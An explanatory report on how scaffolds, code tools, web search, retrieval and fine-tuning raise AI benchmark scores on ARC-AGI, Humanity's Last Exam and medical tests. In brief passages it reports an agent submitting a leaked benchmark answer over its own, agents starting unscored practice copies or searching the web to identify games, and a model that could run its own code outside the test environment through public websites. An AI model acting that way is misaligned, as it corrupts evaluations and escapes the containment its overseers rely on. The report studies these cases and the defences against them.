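Later in 2024, Jeremy Berman beat Greenblatt's score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at most 500 programs per puzzle. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (Berman, 2024) describes his evolutionary method. The model writes a first batch of programs, and the system ranks them by how many examples they solve and then by how many cells they get right. The best programs go into new prompts as "parents" for the model to improve. Some prompts combine several parents that solve different examples, so that rare insights are not lost. The system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, while Sonnet scored 14% with a plain prompt.

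The contribution of the evolution itself is unclear. Berman tested it on 60 training puzzles, generating 200 programs for each. Four generations of 50 programs solved 45 puzzles and a single batch of 200 solved 42, a difference that could easily be chance. Sonnet's higher starting score probably explains part of the improvement over Greenblatt's result.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better than both systems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7% on the semi-private set with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. By contrast, Chollet and colleagues estimate that Greenblatt's approach would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%. The 1,024-sample run used 172 times as much compute as the six-sample run, so each doubling of compute added about 1.6 points, roughly half of Greenblatt's rate.

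OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize could not tell how much that helped. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that no amount of extra compute would have produced it with GPT-4. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, much as Greenblatt's system searched through programs. If so, the model itself does the kind of search that previously required a scaffold. o3 was a new model, not an enhanced GPT-4o, but its score shows that a developer's training can outperform an outsider's elaborate system within six months.

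### How Greenblatt's predictions fared

Greenblatt had assigned probabilities to several predictions, two of which compared AI systems with typical workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He guessed that these workers would solve about 70% of the public evaluation puzzles.

| Prediction | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three top engineers with a year, $10 million of compute and the ability to fine-tune GPT-4o could beat typical workers for under $100 per puzzle | 70% | Supported by o3, though not tested directly |
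| The same team could reach 85% | 35% | Not shown: o3 passed 85% only at a much higher cost |
| A next-generation model with much better vision would beat typical workers using his exact method | 60% | Not scored |
| The same model and method would reach 85% | 30% | Not scored |
| Next-generation models would substantially improve on the test | 80% | Correct |

After o3 appeared, Greenblatt judged his predictions reasonable but perhaps slightly underconfident about AI progress. The first two predictions are hard to settle because o3 was a new model with much more general training, not a version of GPT-4o that a small team had fine-tuned for these puzzles. He thought OpenAI had probably spent much less than the stated budget specifically on ARC-AGI.

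### Refinement loops on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the same format but has more complex puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. It identifies the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a system writes a candidate solution, checks it, uses the result to improve it, and repeats. Greenblatt's repair step was a single round of this loop.

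The clearest measurement comes from a loop that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize (2025) verified the loop's score and the scores of two plain models. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) adds figures for Deep Think, Google's own mode for longer reasoning.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
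| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | 54% | about $31 |

The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points at about 38 times the cost. It also beat Google's slower mode at less than half the price. Poetiq reports that the same loop brought Opus 4.5 to a similar level for about $60 per puzzle. That would be a gain of roughly 16 points, smaller than Gemini's because Opus started higher. The gains from such loops may not carry over to other work, since Chollet and colleagues describe the ones they had seen as domain-specific.

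By then the puzzles were also more familiar to the models. While checking Gemini 3, ARC Prize noticed that Deep Think's reasoning used the test's standard colours for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles but could not say how much this raised the scores.

Plain models passed Poetiq's 54% within months. The website IntuitionLabs lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3% in March 2026, a later Deep Think result at 84.6%, and two newer refinement systems at 95.1% and 97.9%. If these scores are comparable, the best refinement systems were still about 10 to 15 points ahead, with little room left for improvement.

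In October 2024, Knoop predicted that the winning solution would come from an outsider, not a commercial lab training massive models. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 two months later, but the competition's main prize requires an open system that runs on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 competition. The best score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and all the winning systems can run offline.

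## Why did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3?

GPT-6 Astra got both scores on the same set of games, but with different scaffolds. The scaffolds differed mainly in how much of its earlier work Astra still had access to when choosing its next move.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with games that a player explores turn by turn. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 handmade games, all without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal, and apply what it learned on one level to the next. In one game, the player must turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to copy a pattern.

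The score depends on how few actions a player needs. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The score compares a player's number of actions on each completed level with this baseline, then combines the results across levels and games, so 62.7% doesn't mean that Astra won 62.7% of the games. People can solve every game, according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). But OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored about 48%, presumably because most people left some levels unfinished or took more actions than the baseline.

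Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses a semi-private set for official scores, which has 55 games according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The technical report calls the public games an easier demonstration set, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* calls them harder than the semi-private set. Either way, scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

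In the first results, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and attributed the failures to the models' reasoning. For example, a model might complete a level by luck, keep its mistaken theory of the rules and get stuck on the next level.

### The two settings OpenAI changed

In July 2026, OpenAI found another cause while examining GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. The official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. It kept a record of the moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages, including the record of Sol's early moves.

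OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and use compaction when a conversation grows too long. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The shorter output supports OpenAI's explanation, since a model that can see its earlier reasoning doesn't need to repeat it. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so the contribution of each setting is unknown.

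Sol's official score of 7.8%, often quoted as its original score, is from the semi-private games, while its 38.3% is from the public games. Comparing the two makes the gain look almost fivefold, but it was about threefold on the same games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has a similar problem because it compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%.

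### Astra's results in both scaffolds

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider's adapter | Approximate cost, standard scaffold | Approximate cost, provider's adapter |
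|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores came from runs at different effort levels. At maximum effort in both scaffolds, the adapter added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. At high effort, it added 45 points and cut the cost by more than half. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it was about 3.7 times faster with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, assuming the set still had 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

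The bottom row suggests that the standard scaffold lost more than private reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably came from compaction and from keeping more of the conversation.

In the standard scaffold, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model with reasoning off does more of its thinking in visible text, which it can carry forward as notes. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since ARC Prize runs each setup only once.

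Astra scored far higher than Sol even in the standard scaffold, with 62.7% against 7.8% on the semi-private games. Its notes may help explain this. ARC Prize found them unusually precise and dense, with a shorthand Astra invented for recording positions, rules and unfinished plans. The standard scaffold therefore partly tests how well a model writes notes for its own later use. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison mixes the effect of a better model with that of a better scaffold.

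With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

### What outside scaffolds did for Claude Opus 5

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's official score as 30.16%. ARC Prize had little time before the release and tested the model only at high effort. Several outside teams then reported scores close to 100% using their own scaffolds.

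*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that gives a model a lasting Python session, saved histories and the ability to start subagents. Its summary reports a rise from 30% to 95.5% without naming the model, but the 30% matches Opus 5's official score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* is a vendor's report on its own toolkit. The toolkit logs every move, and Opus 5 can search the log with ordinary file and command-line tools. Opus 5 also wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. NVIDIA used a scaffold called AVO, which has a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it stops making progress.

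| Setup for Opus 5 | Games | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaffold | Semi-private | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| Prime Agent | Public | 95.5% | Karten and colleagues |
| Strands | 25 games, evidently the public set | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| AVO | Public | 100% | NVIDIA |

The baseline comes from different games, so we can't conclude that these scaffolds added 65 to 70 points. NVIDIA also used a different level of reasoning effort and warns readers not to treat the gap as a measure of what AVO contributed. Karten and colleagues likewise say that the official scores put their result in context but don't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

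The difference between the game sets is probably too small to explain most of the gap. Sol's scores on the two sets differed by less than 6 points in the standard scaffold, and ARC Prize treats differences of up to 15 points as normal. The other possible explanations are the scaffold, the reasoning effort and possible familiarity with the public games, which came out before Opus 5. All three outside scaffolds did more than restore lost memory, because they also let the model run code, which ARC Prize's scaffolds do not by default.

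### Were elaborate designs needed?

Many outside scaffolds ask the agent to build a working simulation of each game. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether this helps by adding one requirement at a time:

1. The agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
2. It also writes and maintains a program that simulates the game.
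3. The scaffold regularly prompts it to simplify its description and program.
4. The agent checks that the program exactly reproduces every recorded move, using testing tools that Rodionov supplies.

Each version played the 25 public games once with each model and effort level. The Sol results come from a later version of the scaffold, which Rodionov tested only with the simplest and fullest designs.

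| Model and effort | Written description | With simulation | With simplification | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

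The fullest design always scored highest, but often by a small margin, and it used about 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as the written description by Rodionov's weighted count. Requiring a simulation without the other steps lowered the score in three of four cases. A better model or more reasoning usually made a larger difference than the design. With Sol at maximum effort, a written description was enough to complete all 183 levels in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

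Even the simplest version gave the model much more to work with than ARC Prize's scaffolds did, because it ran inside Codex and let the model save files and run Python. On the public games, Sol at maximum effort scored 38.3% with OpenAI's two memory settings and no tools, and 96.0% in Codex with a written description. By this rough comparison, restoring its memory accounted for less than a third of the rise from 13.3% to 96.0%. The rest came from some combination of code, saved files, prompts and other differences between the setups, and nobody has measured their effects separately.

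However, memory and code did not guarantee a good score. A general-purpose scaffold with both scored 5.2% on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* in May 2026. A system with six specialised agents scored 38.1% for $18,000, while a single agent scored 99.9% for $654 in July. These are mostly self-reported results on the public games. The entries also use different models, so some of the improvement probably came from newer models.

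Coding tools can inflate scores as well. Rodionov found that his early scaffolds leaked enough information for an agent to identify the game, search the web or start a second copy for unscored practice. He closed these routes and excluded the affected results. He could not rule out that GPT-5.5 and Sol had been trained on the public games, since both models came out after the games did. Astra's results are stronger evidence of a scaffold's effect, because ARC Prize tested the same model on the same unpublished games.

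### Why ARC Prize now reports both scores

According to ARC Prize, the standard scaffold measures how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed.

Both questions are reasonable. ARC Prize argues that the standard scaffold supplies everything needed to solve the games, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. On this view, discarding whatever the model doesn't write down is part of the test. But someone building a product with Astra can use the adapter's features, so the standard score is a poor estimate of what that product could do.

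ARC Prize still needs to limit what a scaffold may contain, because a scaffold can supply a person's understanding of the games in place of the model's. ARC Prize demonstrated this in April 2026 with a scaffold that had as much human intelligence as possible built in. It scored 95.3% on the public games, when unaided models were scoring below 1% on the official test.

In a reply to OpenAI reported by The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out scaffolds that are designed for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He said general settings are acceptable if the provider did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to every customer. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between providers less equal, but accepted that as long as testers report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels.

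Even the standard scaffold changed in June 2026, when ARC Prize rewrote its prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. The near-zero scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 therefore came from a prompt that encouraged note-keeping less, so they are hard to compare with Astra's 62.7%.

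By November 2026, the leading models had little room left to improve on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The summary table doesn't show which scaffold produced each score.

### A removed handicap

Most post-training enhancements raise the cost per task, as Greenblatt's thousands of programs did. The adapter raised Astra's score while making it faster and cheaper. This suggests that the standard scaffold had been wasting the model's work, and that much of the 37-point gain came from stopping that waste.

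The gain should not be added to scores on tests without that handicap. A model answering a single science question has no earlier moves to lose. Coding agents usually keep their history, and in Lewis's experiment, better memory management made no measurable difference once the context window was large enough.

Prime Agent's benefit varied across other tests. Karten and colleagues ran Opus 5 in Prime Agent and in Claude Code on nine tests involving long texts or long tasks. On seven, the two scores were within 2 points. Prime Agent led by 5 points on a test of instruction following and by 16 points on a test of long reasoning.

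The same fault can still affect other tests that take many turns. OpenAI says it previously traced surprisingly low scores on another public benchmark to a generic scaffold that dropped the model's reasoning. Before trusting a low score on such a test, a reader should check whether the scaffold passes the model's reasoning back to it after each step and what the scaffold does when the context window fills.

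## How much do code execution, retrieval and web search add?

Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answers 60.9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) without tools, and 65.0% when it can search the web and run code. Tools raise the score of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on the same test from 42.7% to 60.0%. The gain depends on what the model lacks without tools, and can also depend on whether the test's answers are online.

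### How a tool call works

A tool call is one turn of the agent loop described earlier. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of the search tool followed by a query. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context.

Using a tool doesn't change the model's weights, so the tool helps only through the text it returns. Toolformer needed its own fine-tuning to write tool requests, but developers now train general models to write them before release. Google lists tool use as a feature of Gemini 2.5 Pro but not of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

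Code execution makes up for unreliable calculation. Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers below one million whose digits add up to 27. It can do this with algebra but may make a mistake. A program of a few lines can test every number and return the count, 55,252. Code can also check an answer that the model reached by other means.

Retrieval finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt, which gives the model material it never saw in training, such as a company's contracts. Web search does the same with the open web, which helps with recent events and obscure facts. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes web search as two steps. The agent runs a search that returns a ranked list of links with short extracts, then opens the promising pages and pulls out what it needs.

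### Scores with and without tools

Scale AI's official leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) excludes tool use, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, so most paired scores, with and without tools, come from the models' developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives such pairs for three Claude models on HLE, and one pair on ArXivMath, which takes research-level questions from the abstracts of new mathematics papers. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises how Anthropic tested that model.

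LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists GPT-5.5's score with tools and both of DeepSeek's scores. GPT-5.5's lower score, apparently the one without tools, comes from BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*. Wang and colleagues quote both of Grok 4's scores. The last two rows, from *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), cover AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students.

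| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Tools and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | Search, page fetching and code; up to 1 million tokens in both runs |
| HLE | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | Described in an earlier Anthropic card |
| HLE | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | Described in an earlier Anthropic card |
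| HLE | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | Search, page fetching and code; up to 3 million tokens with compaction |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | Not recorded |
| HLE | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | Maximum effort; tools not described |
| HLE | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.8% | 51.5% | 13.7 | Maximum effort; tools not described |
| HLE | Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | Web access |
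| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 | Maximum effort; four runs on each of 49 problems |
| AIME 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 100% | 5.0 | Code execution |
| AIME 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 100% | 13.0 | Code execution |

Some of the newest models have no pair of HLE scores with and without tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an HLE score only with tools (57.2%), and Google DeepMind left HLE out of its launch table for Gemini 4.

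The gains within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows, because each developer chose its own tools and limits. Even within a row, the tools may not be the only difference. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens with tools. If its run without tools had a smaller budget, some of the 7.9 points came from the extra tokens, which AISI found can add a lot on HLE. Fable 5.1 had the same limit in both runs, so its 4.1-point gain is a cleaner measure of what tools add.

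### Where tools help most

Code execution helped most on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a program can often find it by trying the possibilities. With code execution, Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 87% to 100%. Gemini 3 Pro also reached 100%, but gained only 5 points because it started at 95%.

Fable 5.1 got 39% of HLE questions wrong without tools, so it had room to improve, but tools removed only about a tenth of its errors, compared with about 30% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The most likely reason is that Fable 5.1 already knew many of the facts that DeepSeek V4 Pro had to look up, and its remaining errors were mostly on questions where it lacked the right idea. HLE's questions are meant to be hard for specialists and to resist a quick internet search. For example, a model can use a search engine to find a theorem, but it still has to recognise that the theorem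 applies.

The three newest Claude models in the table fit this explanation. As the score without tools rose from 56.6% to 60.9%, the gain from tools fell from 7.0 points to 4.1. But weaker models don't always gain more. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored lower than V4 Pro without tools and also gained less from them, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of a question to search for the right thing and use what it finds.

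None of the HLE pairs separates the effect of search from that of code. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) isolated search in *Search-Time Data Contamination* by running three research agents from the company Perplexity with and without web access. For the most thorough agent, Sonar Deep Research, search roughly tripled the score on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Search made almost no difference to any agent's score on GPQA, the science test, and Han and colleagues conclude that the models could answer most of its questions from what they already knew.

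Current models already score so high on some of these tests that tools can add little. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so further tools could add at most 4 points to the first score and 2.4 to the second.

### When retrieved documents help and when they mislead

A retrieved document is most useful when it contains the answer, and one that merely resembles the question can be useless or harmful. Wang and colleagues tested this with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, on six sets of medical questions. They recorded every page the agent opened and had a second model judge whether the page revealed the answer.

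On MedMCQA, a large set of exam questions, the agent found the text of the question without its answer in 115 cases. It got 62% of those right, compared with 84% when its search turned up a likely source of exam questions but it opened no page containing the question or the answer. These pages may not have caused the errors, since the agent may search for the exact wording mainly when it is stuck. The share of correct provisional answers actually rose from 14% just before the agent opened such a page to 26% just after. Still, these results are no reason to expect that text that only looks relevant will reliably help.

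In other cases the page clearly misled the agent. Websites often list the options of a multiple-choice question in a different order from the benchmark. An agent that copies the letter "C" from such a page may pick the wrong option even though the page's answer is correct. Tongyi sometimes detected the mismatch and corrected the error one or two steps later.

Longer context windows have made retrieval optional for some collections, because a user can put every document into the prompt. OpenAI tests how well models use such long prompts with MRCR, in which the model must reproduce the reply to one of eight near-identical requests in a long conversation. On conversations of about 512,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and Astra scored 96.3%.

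Combining facts from many places in a long text is harder. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a list of connections in a network, and the model must find the points a certain number of steps from a starting point. Google DeepMind reports that Astra scored 71.8% on prompts of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2%. Both tests use artificial tasks, and neither compares a full prompt with retrieval from the same documents. Still, the results suggest that the best current models can use most of a long prompt, which was much less true of Sol.

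Retrieval is still cheaper than filling the context window. At Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, a million-token prompt costs $10 per question, although reusing the same text may cost less. A prompt with 20,000 tokens of well-chosen passages costs 20 cents. Large archives and the web are also too large to fit in any context window.

Agents on long tasks can also need to search their own history, because compaction may drop details such as why an earlier repair failed. OpenAI has therefore added an experimental feature to Codex that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows.

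### When the test's answers are online

Web search can inflate a score if the model finds the benchmark online. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination. It happens during the test, so a model that never saw the questions in training can still copy the answers.

Han and colleagues logged the sources that Perplexity's agents used and checked them for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. They found copies for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. In one log, Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer with the one in the dataset, then submitted the dataset's answer.

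Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, this would lower the whole HLE score by no more than about half a point. The drop also shows that the leaked answers had raised accuracy. Comparing affected with unaffected questions could not show this, since the two groups might differ in difficulty.

Copies on other sites could still have helped the agents. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages published before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those without search. The excluded pages may include copied answers, but they also include legitimate sources, so the whole drop can't be attributed to leakage. Perplexity's date filter also misses pages that lack a date.

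Wang and colleagues looked for leaked answers on any site. They counted the questions for which Tongyi opened a page that revealed the answer, and the last column below is calculated from those counts.

| Medical test | Without search | With search | Gain in points | Questions with a revealed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
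| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| HLE (149 medical questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |

The share in the last column is roughly the most that copying could have added. On MedXpertQA, that is less than 1 point of the 12-point gain, so nearly all of the gain came from research rather than copying, unless the detector missed many leaks. On Medbullets, where people checked the detector's results, it found 83% of the leaks. On MedQA, MMLU and Medbullets, copying could in principle account for the whole gain.

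MedMCQA is the most exposed of the six to leaked answers, because its questions have circulated for years on exam-preparation sites. Without search, Tongyi scored about the same on MedMCQA as on Medbullets, but search raised its MedMCQA score five times as much. Leaks don't seem to explain most of that difference, because Tongyi with search still scores about 85% when every question with a revealed answer is left out, less than 3 points below its full result. This assumes that the remaining questions were about as hard as the excluded ones, since Wang and colleagues don't report the scores without search separately for the two groups.

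Wang and colleagues put the inflation on HLE at up to 4%. Tongyi scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 where no likely source of benchmark questions appeared in the search results, a gap that matches their figure. But the agent opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copying can explain at most about 2 points of the gap. The rest may reflect other differences between the questions.

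A high leakage rate may inflate a score only slightly. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have added no more than about 2 points.

Whether a source counts as a leak can also depend on what the test is meant to measure. Valyu, a research agent that seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in that database, Wang and colleagues count leaks in 78% of cases. Finding the article that answers a question defeats the purpose of testing unaided reasoning, but a doctor would want a research tool to find it.

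### How testers limit leaks

Blocking sites is the usual defence. Meta, for example, blocked Hugging Face and three other sites when it tested its Muse Spark 1.1 model on HLE, according to LLM Reference. Blocklists are never complete, because anyone can upload another copy of the test. Benchmarks often include a "canary string", a unique marker that helps developers keep the test out of their training data, but Han and colleagues found copies with the string removed.

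Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss HLE and, as a second check, has Claude Opus 5 read every transcript and flag answers that seem to come from such a source. It marks confirmed cases as wrong. In February 2026, an improved detector found three more cases for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic (2026) lowered that model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Anthropic also restricts which pages the model can open. In internal tests, it found that a model able to fetch any address could send its own code through public websites and run it outside the test environment. The model may now open only addresses that have already appeared in its search results or on earlier pages.

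These precautions make Anthropic's gains of 4 to 7 points more trustworthy than DeepSeek's gains of 14 to 17. LLM Reference gives no details of the tools behind DeepSeek's results, so readers can't tell how much of those gains, if any, came from leaked answers.

### A worked example

A tester can separate the gains from legitimate lookup, calculation and leaked answers by running the same model several times with different tools and the same token budget. In an example with illustrative numbers, the test has 1,000 questions.

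| Run | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No tools | 400 |
| Code only | 430 |
| Search only, with leaked answers blocked | 450 |
| Code and search, with leaked answers blocked | 485 |
| Code and search, with nothing blocked | 500 |

The headline gain is 10 points, from 40% to 50%. It breaks down like this:

- Calculation adds 3 points, because code alone brings 30 more correct answers.
- Honest lookup adds 5 points, because search alone brings 50 more.
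- Questions that need both tools add half a point. With leaks blocked, code and search together bring 85 more correct answers, 5 more than the sum of their separate gains. One of these questions might require an obscure measurement and then a long calculation with it.
- Leaked answers add the last 1.5 points, which disappear when the tester blocks them.

Suppose the model found leaked answers to 40 questions in the final run and got all 40 right. With the leaks blocked, it still solved 25 of them, so the leakage rate is 4% but the leaks inflated the score by only 1.5 points. If the tester instead marked all 40 as wrong, as Anthropic does with confirmed cases, the score would be 46.0%. That is 2.5 points below the 48.5% the model achieved without the leaks, so this method gives a conservative estimate.

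The tester would also have to repeat each run, since a difference of 5 questions in 1,000 could easily be due to chance. Developers rarely publish more than the first and last rows, which show the total gain but not its causes.

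## How much does narrow fine-tuning bring out?

Narrow fine-tuning brings out the most when something, such as a habit of refusing, stops a model from using what it knows. For example, fine-tuning on one worked example can restore an ability that researchers have trained a model to hide. Fine-tuning brings out much less when the developer has already trained the model thoroughly for that kind of work. When OpenAI used its best training methods to make its own open model better at hacking exercises, the scores barely improved.

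### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are example tasks with good answers. For each demonstration, the training program adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to every token of the answer. The program may go through the whole set several times, and each pass is called an epoch.

Training all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use parameter-efficient methods, which train far fewer numbers. The best known, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large matrix of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, training only those two. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. Two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, have about 66,000 in total, or 0.4% as many.

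*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So few weights can't store much new knowledge, which suggests that most of the ability was already in the model.

Reinforcement learning on one type of task requires a way to score answers but no demonstrations. The model attempts many problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will produce about six correct answers in 640. One that succeeds in 0.01% will usually produce none, so training has nothing to reinforce.

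### Did the training reveal an ability or teach one?

A model that scores 20% before fine-tuning and 60% after it may have learned a new skill, or it may have started using one it already had. The difference matters for safety because a handful of examples may unlock an existing skill, while teaching a new one requires someone to collect enough good data. Compute is rarely the obstacle, since Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning takes little of it.

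Scores alone can't settle which of these happened, because an ability that a model never shows looks the same as one it lacks. Researchers therefore look for other signs:

- **Few examples.** One solved problem can't teach a model mathematics. If a single demonstration produces a large gain, the model probably knew how to solve such problems already.
- **Transfer.** If training on algebra also raises scores in geometry, the training probably changed something general, such as how hard the model tries or whether it reasons before answering.
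- **A weaker model with the same training.** If a much weaker model improves just as much, the examples probably supplied the skill. If only the stronger model improves, it probably had the skill to begin with, although stronger models also learn faster.

All three signs can mislead when the model has only learned the format of the answers. A test may mark a correct answer wrong because it lacks the words "The answer is", and one example is enough to teach a model to include those words, whether the model is strong or weak.

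Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn the first sign into a measurement. They start from the model's loss on an example, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0 bits for a model that is certain and right, and 2 bits for one that guesses among four options. The excess description length (EDL) adds up how much worse the model did on each training example than the finished model does on new ones:

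EDL = sum over all training examples of (loss just before training on the example − average loss of the final model on new examples)

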